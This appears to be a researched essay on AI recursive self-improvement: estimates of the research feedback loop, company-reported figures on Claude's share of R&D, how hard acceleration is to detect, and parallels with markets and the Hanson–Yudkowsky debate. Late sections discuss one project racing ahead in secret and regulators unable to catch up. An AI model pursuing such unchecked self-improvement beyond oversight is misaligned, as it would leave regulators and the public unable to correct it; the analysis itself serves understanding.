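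Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have explored whether software alone could drive an explosion. One argument that it could is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. A counterargument is that findings from small models may not hold for large ones. Experiments would then have to grow along with the largest models, cancelling the gain.

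Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists who worked with Cunningham, tried to settle the question in 2025 by estimating the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their findings were inconclusive. In an Epoch AI article the same year, Anson Ho and Whitfill wrote that the debate "needs experiments". The ideal experiment would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but it would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the inputs are poor substitutes, doubling either alone should help little, while doubling both should help a lot. The managers' answers would be guesses, but outsiders would still have more information than they do now.

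### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation multiplies the strengths of three links, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

The first link is the return to research. When efficiency grows steadily, the ratio $a/b$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1, and each doubling of efficiency has required a doubling of research input. The second link is the effect of efficiency on capability, with each doubling of efficiency adding about 4.5 points to the index. The third is the effect of capability on research effort. The loop sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort,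 which is an increase of about 15% per point.

To see whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the researchers conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they add that the loops seem to be strengthening.

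The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. It also describes staff productivity, while much of the cost of research is computing power. If salaries are a third of research costs, as one older estimate roughly suggests, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point.

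The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research input, each doubling of efficiency would then have required less than half a doubling of research input, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The generous 9% estimate would exceed that threshold, but the 3% estimate still would not. The return may also have risen recently, which the average since early 2025 would not show. If staff productivity went from double to quadruple during only the last four points, the recent return would be about 17% per point.

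It therefore seems more likely than not that the loop falls short, but nobody knows how much more likely. Two of the authors say in their METR note that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

### What AI companies report

Most evidence about AI doing AI research comes from the companies that build AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

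Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figures are good evidence that the division of labour is changing, but they do not measure speed. If Claude leads a task that used to take a person a day, and the person then spends a day checking the result, the index rises even though development is no faster.

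Anthropic's method could also introduce bias. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026. Claude investigated how staff carried out each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Both models might tend to overrate AI's contribution. The July records might also contain more work that suits Claude than records from February would.

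All figures in the next table are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues collected the second, third and fifth, and Li and colleagues report the fourth.

| What the company measured | Result | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of research work that Claude leads | Under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Whether research got faster |
| Anthropic: code that each engineer adds per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Whether the code was worth adding |
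| Anthropic: staff estimates of their own productivity | About 4 times as high with Claude | Whether the staff are right |
| OpenAI: running time of AI agents | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday by mid-August 2026 | How much of the work succeeded |
| OpenAI: share of research computing used by coding agents | 100 times as high after six months | How small the share was at first |

OpenAI also published a chart of its median researcher's daily spending on AI, which rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Companies rarely spend that much on a tool that doesn't help, so this is some evidence of usefulness. But spending doesn't measure output, since an agent that fails ten times before it succeeds costs more than one that succeeds at once.

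Self-assessments are a weaker guide. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that it had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's wider 2026 survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff. The two groups used different models and did different work, so the gap does not show that either group is wrong.

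Evidence of better research judgement would be more telling, because the need for judgement is one thing that could keep people involved in AI research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. That is a real advance if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic chose the decisions and ran the test.

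Anthropic describes three possible futures, according to The Decoder. Progress may stall, AI may keep making research more efficient while people choose its direction, or AI may come to improve itself fully. The company places itself on the second path. One of its founders, Jack Clark, went further in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In a survey by METR in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that the growth rate of the computing power behind AI, adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. These forecasts are about different events, and either could happen without the other.

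### How soon could anyone tell?

An observer who wanted to know whether the loop had begun to speed up would need some patience. Li and colleagues studied an ideal case in which the observer sees every new idea arrive and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. The question is whether ideas arrive at a constant rate, which gives exponential growth, or at a rising one. For an error rate of 5%, the number of ideas the observer needs is approximately

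$$n = 3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

where $\ell = (a-b)\ln(1+h)$ and $h$ is the improvement from each idea. With their illustrative gap of 0.39 between $a$ and $b$, and ideas that each improve capability by 10%, $\ell$ is about 0.037 and the observer needs about 29 ideas. By then, capability has grown roughly sixteenfold. If progress comes in steps of 1%, the observer needs about 129 ideas, but capability has grown less than fourfold. Acceleration is therefore easier to catch early when progress comes in many small steps than when it comes in a few large ones.

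Real observers are much worse off because they don't know the strength of the acceleration beforehand, and they see model releases and benchmark scores instead of individual ideas. More computing power can raise those scores without any feedback from AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that it may be difficult either to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance, and that nearly all the evidence depends on patchy information that companies release voluntarily. Cunningham and colleagues list information that would help, including how fast algorithms improve inside each company and how the company divides its research spending between researchers, experiments and running its own AI agents. Without the spending breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of a lab's research effort already comes from AI.

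## Whether markets contain anything like recursive self-improvement

Sanyal and colleagues claim in one sentence, without argument, that capital markets have no parallel to recursive self-improvement. But markets are full of positive feedback, and some of it looks a lot like self-improvement. In a true parallel, each gain would make the next one easier to achieve, as a better AI model might be better at AI research, so money attracting more money would not be enough.

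### Profits that breed profits

Reinvestment is the simplest candidate. A fund that earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it doubles about every seven years. If it started with $1 million and kept this up for 200 years, it would have about $190 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. No fund gets near this, partly because good investments are scarce and large orders move prices against the buyer. Even without these limits, the growth rate would stay constant rather than rise, because more money doesn't make a fund's managers better at choosing shares. The same pattern appears in the borderline research loop, where every doubling takes as long as the last.

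The investor George Soros described a loop in markets that he calls reflexivity. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle*, starts from the fact that people in a market try both to understand it and to change it to their advantage. Because their actions alter the facts, they cannot simply check their beliefs against those facts. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, considers this pair of feedback loops an important contribution. Soros complains that behavioural economists study how people misprice assets but ignore how the wrong price then affects the underlying business.

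For example, a company can issue new shares while its share price is too high. Suppose it has a million shares, earns $1 a share, and trades at $30, while similar businesses sell for ten times their earnings. It issues 100,000 shares for $3 million and buys a business that earns $300,000 a year. It now earns $1.3 million on 1.1 million shares, or $1.18 a share. Investors see an 18% rise in earnings per share, which seems to justify the high price, and the company can do it again.

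The investors' mistaken belief has become partly true, but the two businesses together earn only what they earned before. The loop depends on the gap between price and value, and Soros writes that such a process "cannot go on forever" because the gap eventually becomes too wide to ignore. A research loop doesn't need such a gap, because a training method that halves the computing power a model needs will work whether or not investors believe in it. Disappointed investors could still slow the loop by refusing to pay for more chips.

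### Bubbles and research loops share an equation

*Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) defines a bubble as a period in which a price grows faster than exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. This happens because buyers imitate one another, so a rising price attracts more of them.

They illustrate this with a population of two that grows by 2% a year, with the growth rate doubling whenever the population does. As with Solomonoff's accelerating computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the population reaches infinity after 69.3 years. This calculation holds the growth rate constant between doublings. If the rate rose continuously with the population, the population would reach infinity after 50 years.

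*Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) writes growth of this kind as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^m$$

If $m$ is 1, growth is exponential. If $m$ is greater than 1, $x$ reaches infinity at a finite date. The fully automated research loop, with a fixed stock of chips, follows the same equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = K A^{1+a-b}$$

where $K$ is a constant. Its exponent exceeds 1 when $a$ exceeds $b$, which is the growth condition from before. The loop that reached infinity after 93 months has an exponent of 1.2, while the population that would take 50 years has an exponent of 2.

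The shared equation describes very different processes.

| | Bubble | Research loop |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | A price | What AI can do with a given amount of computing power |
| Why growth speeds up | Rising prices attract buyers | Better AI does more research |
| What slows it | Buyers or credit run out | Ideas get harder to find, or chips, data or time run short |
| What is left afterwards | An asset whose price may collapse | The methods found so far |

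A bubble can double the price of a house without improving the house. *Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) describes how an asset's price becomes less and less tied to its underlying value during a bubble, which makes the market increasingly unstable. The bubble's growth therefore creates the conditions for its reversal. When AI is used to improve AI, progress can stall, but developers keep the better algorithms they have already found.

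The contrast is less sharp when a bubble pays for something useful. Sornette and Cauwels cite the venture capitalist William Janeway, who argues that speculation has helped finance new technology for some 250 years. Shares in AI companies could be in a bubble while the money raised buys chips for a genuine research loop. Investment would rise in much the same way with or without the loop, so a better test is whether AI can do more with a fixed amount of computing power.

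It is also doubtful how well Sornette's model predicts crashes. Sornette and Cauwels report that a June 2005 paper warned of a radical change in the US housing market by mid-2006, and prices did peak in 2006. But they are reporting their own success, which means little without a count of the failures. Their observatory in Zurich monitors more than 25,000 price series every day. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would give at least 250 false warnings at once, and some of those prices would fall anyway. By their definition, a bubble can also end without a crash, which makes a failed prediction harder to identify.

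The end date is also hard to estimate. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted similar curves to population, output and share indices. They admit that many different solutions fit almost equally well. The equation can describe how imitation speeds up a price rise even if it is not much use for predicting when the crash will come.

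### Running to stay in place

Trading firms improve their methods and can spend their profits on improving them further. This is closer to a research loop, but competition can cancel the benefit. Markose, Tsang and Martinez Jaramillo (2005), in *The Red Queen Principle and the Emergence of Efficient Financial Markets*, name this effect after Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

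Suppose ten firms split $100 million a year equally from trading on economic news. One spends $2 million on a faster connection and wins most of the trades. The other nine then buy the same connection, and each firm again makes $10 million, less the $2 million it spent. A fast connection also doesn't help much in designing a faster one. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York, so a firm whose signal takes 4.1 milliseconds can barely get any faster.

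Strategies have no such physical limit. Markose's *Computability and Evolutionary Complexity* (2005) treats markets as complex adaptive systems in which competition keeps producing novelty. Rivals can exploit a predictable trader, so traders gain by doing something new. But unlike a better training method, which still works after everyone has copied it, a surprising strategy loses its value as rivals learn to expect it.

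Arms races can nevertheless make all the competitors more capable. Robson (2005), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems and the Red Queen*, argues that they help explain why organisms became more complex, and that they may have driven the evolution of high human intelligence. AI developers could be in such a race. If two companies' models improve equally fast, neither company wins customers from the other, but both models may become better at research. The Red Queen effect therefore explains why an improvement may earn no lasting profit, but it doesn't prevent self-improvement when the competitors are racing to build something that can do research.

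### A century of financial innovation

Financial innovations can also build on one another. For example, bankers packaged mortgages into securities, then packaged slices of those securities into new ones. If each innovation made the next easier and customers shared in the gains, financial services should have become much cheaper over time.

In *Has the US Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?*, Philippon (2015) measured the cost of financial intermediation, such as channelling savings to companies and households. The annual cost stayed at roughly 1.5–2% of the assets involved for about 130 years. Finance's share of the US economy was large in the 1920s, small in the 1960s and large again after 1980, mostly because the quantity of assets changed. If the cost per unit of assets had started at 2% and fallen by 1% of its value each year, it would have ended at about 0.5%.

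An earlier draft, Philippon's *Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (2011), even found that the unit cost was higher than it had been a century earlier. It suggested that more trading, of doubtful value to society, had cancelled out the gains from information technology. This fits the Red Queen story well, though other explanations are possible, such as weak competition on fees.

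The percentage can stay level even if bankers have become more productive since 1900. Wages have risen several times over since then, so each employee probably handles several times as many dollars, even after inflation. Finance seems to have kept up with the rest of the economy without pulling ahead. Customers may also get better service for the same fee. Philippon's finding is therefore good evidence against innovation that compounds faster and faster, but it is consistent with ordinary progress.

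### What self-improvement does to the models

None of these candidates is a close match, so models built for capital markets may leave out something important about AI. However, complexity theory already covers agents that learn. In the Santa Fe market, traders dropped forecasting rules that failed and bred new ones. This is ordinary adaptation, because the traders changed their rules but not the method of producing them. The researchers set the form a forecast could take and how often new rules appeared.

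Self-improving traders could change that rate themselves, or invent a kind of forecast that the researchers had not considered. The modeller could then no longer list the possible types of agent in advance. This problem concerns the AI industry more than any particular group of deployed agents. A thousand agents running on one unchanging model may adapt to one another in complicated ways, but ordinary adaptation is enough to describe them. It is no longer enough once they help to build a successor that learns differently.

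Past data can also become misleading. Suppose the 101 agents in the minority game could lengthen their memories by one round a year, starting from three. An observer would see the swings shrink until memory reached six rounds, and might conclude that smarter agents produce smaller swings. The trend would then reverse, with no sign of this in the first three years of data, and by a memory of ten rounds the agents would do little better than if they chose at random.

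Market data also go out of date, and Soros thinks theories of markets hold only for particular times and circumstances, so the difference is one of degree. Suppose a clearing house sets margin from two years of prices, and the trading agents are replaced every three months by a generation that behaves differently. Only the last eighth of the data then describes the current traders. A modeller could treat each generation as a separate system, but this works only if a generation lasts long enough to study.

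Regulators would also fall further behind. Suppose they need 18 months to write a rule. If AI capability doubles every 12 months, it will be 2.8 times as high when the rule takes effect as when work on it began, whenever they start. In the accelerating loop with an exponent of 1.2, the ratio is 2.9 for a regulator who starts at once but about 54 for one who starts five years later. Working twice as fast would reduce the 54 to 5, but a regulator who started another 16 months later would face a ratio of 54 even at the faster speed. These figures illustrate the equation and are not a forecast. They suggest that the agile regulator whom Sanyal and colleagues want would gain time in such a loop but would not catch up.

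Soros observes that financial authorities usually correct their mistakes by watching how markets react. That works less well if the system has changed before a correction takes effect. Regulators could use AI to work faster, but some delays come from consultation and courts, which exist for good reasons.

### The economy as a whole

Sanyal and colleagues' claim concerns capital markets, but the wider economy is a closer parallel to recursive self-improvement. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. Johansen and Sornette show that population, capital, research and technology can together grow faster than exponentially even if none of them would do so alone. The world's population took 123 years to double from one billion to two billion, but only 47 to double again, reaching four billion in 1974. Johansen and Sornette's curves reach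 infinity around 2052, which they interpret as a sign of an abrupt change to a different kind of growth.

The acceleration has ended. The next doubling, to eight billion in 2022, took 48 years. Technology kept improving, but people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to a proportional increase in the number of people with ideas. AI would not have this particular limit, because a developer with enough chips can run more copies of an AI researcher whenever it has the money.

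Johansen and Sornette got their figures for world output from the economist Robin Hanson, who interprets the same history differently. He describes a series of long periods of steady exponential growth, with the economy doubling roughly every thousand years under farming and about every 15 years in the industrial era. He thinks another jump in the growth rate is possible, after which the economy might double in weeks, but he doubts that one AI project would race ahead of everyone else.

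This was the main issue in Hanson's 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which claims to have found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to perfect them in secret, then take over much of the economy. He thought investors should be sceptical, because companies depend on many small innovations made elsewhere and usually do better by trading than by making everything themselves. Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had set out to build tools that would help people build better tools. His ideas spread through the computer industry, but his laboratory did not come to dominate it.

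Yudkowsky replied that an AI could redesign the way it thinks, which neither Engelbart nor any company could do. He pointed out that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans have achieved vastly more. He therefore argued that a few discoveries about intelligence might give one project a huge lead. Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people accumulate and share what they learn.

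Hanson's argument is strong when improvements are easy to copy and come from many places, but weaker when most progress comes from a developer's own AI, running on chips that few rivals can afford. A weakness of Yudkowsky's argument is that even an AI that is brilliant at research may need other companies' chips, data and experimental results, and buying them would keep the project tied to the wider economy.

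Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed another version of distributed improvement in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his "Comprehensive AI Services" model, many systems each perform a limited task, and some of these tasks contribute to developing new AI services. One system might suggest a design, another test it and a third look for security flaws. AI technology as a whole then improves recursively without any single agent improving itself. Drexler thought this could happen very fast.

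Drexler's picture resembles an industry in which firms buy parts from one another and people can inspect the work at each handover. The main objection is that customers may prefer a general agent that does the whole job, because splitting a task among separate services takes effort and loses information. The loop that AI companies describe today runs through staff, tools and experiments, as Drexler expected, but much of the work goes to copies of one general model instead of many specialised services.

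### Telling the two apart

It would be useful to measure how long rivals take to match the leading developer. If they stay about six months behind, improvements are probably still spreading, as Hanson would expect. If the delay grows with each generation, Yudkowsky's view becomes more plausible. Even a constant delay would matter more as growth speeds up. A developer six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but four times as capable if it doubles every three months.

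It would also help to know where the leader's improvements come from. If the company lost access to outside research and could no longer hire from its rivals, a sharp slowdown in its progress would support Hanson, while continued rapid progress driven mainly by its own AI would support Yudkowsky. To judge Drexler's proposal, one could check whether developers can replace one research tool with another supplier's without much loss, and whether people can still test each tool's work separately.

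The easiest evidence to observe may be what companies sell. A developer that lets customers use its best model for AI research spreads the benefits to other firms, including some competitors. If it starts keeping that model for its own researchers because the head start is worth more than the sales, it is behaving more like UberTool. But it might also withhold a model that is dangerous or too expensive to run, so an outsider would need to know the reason before counting the decision as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.
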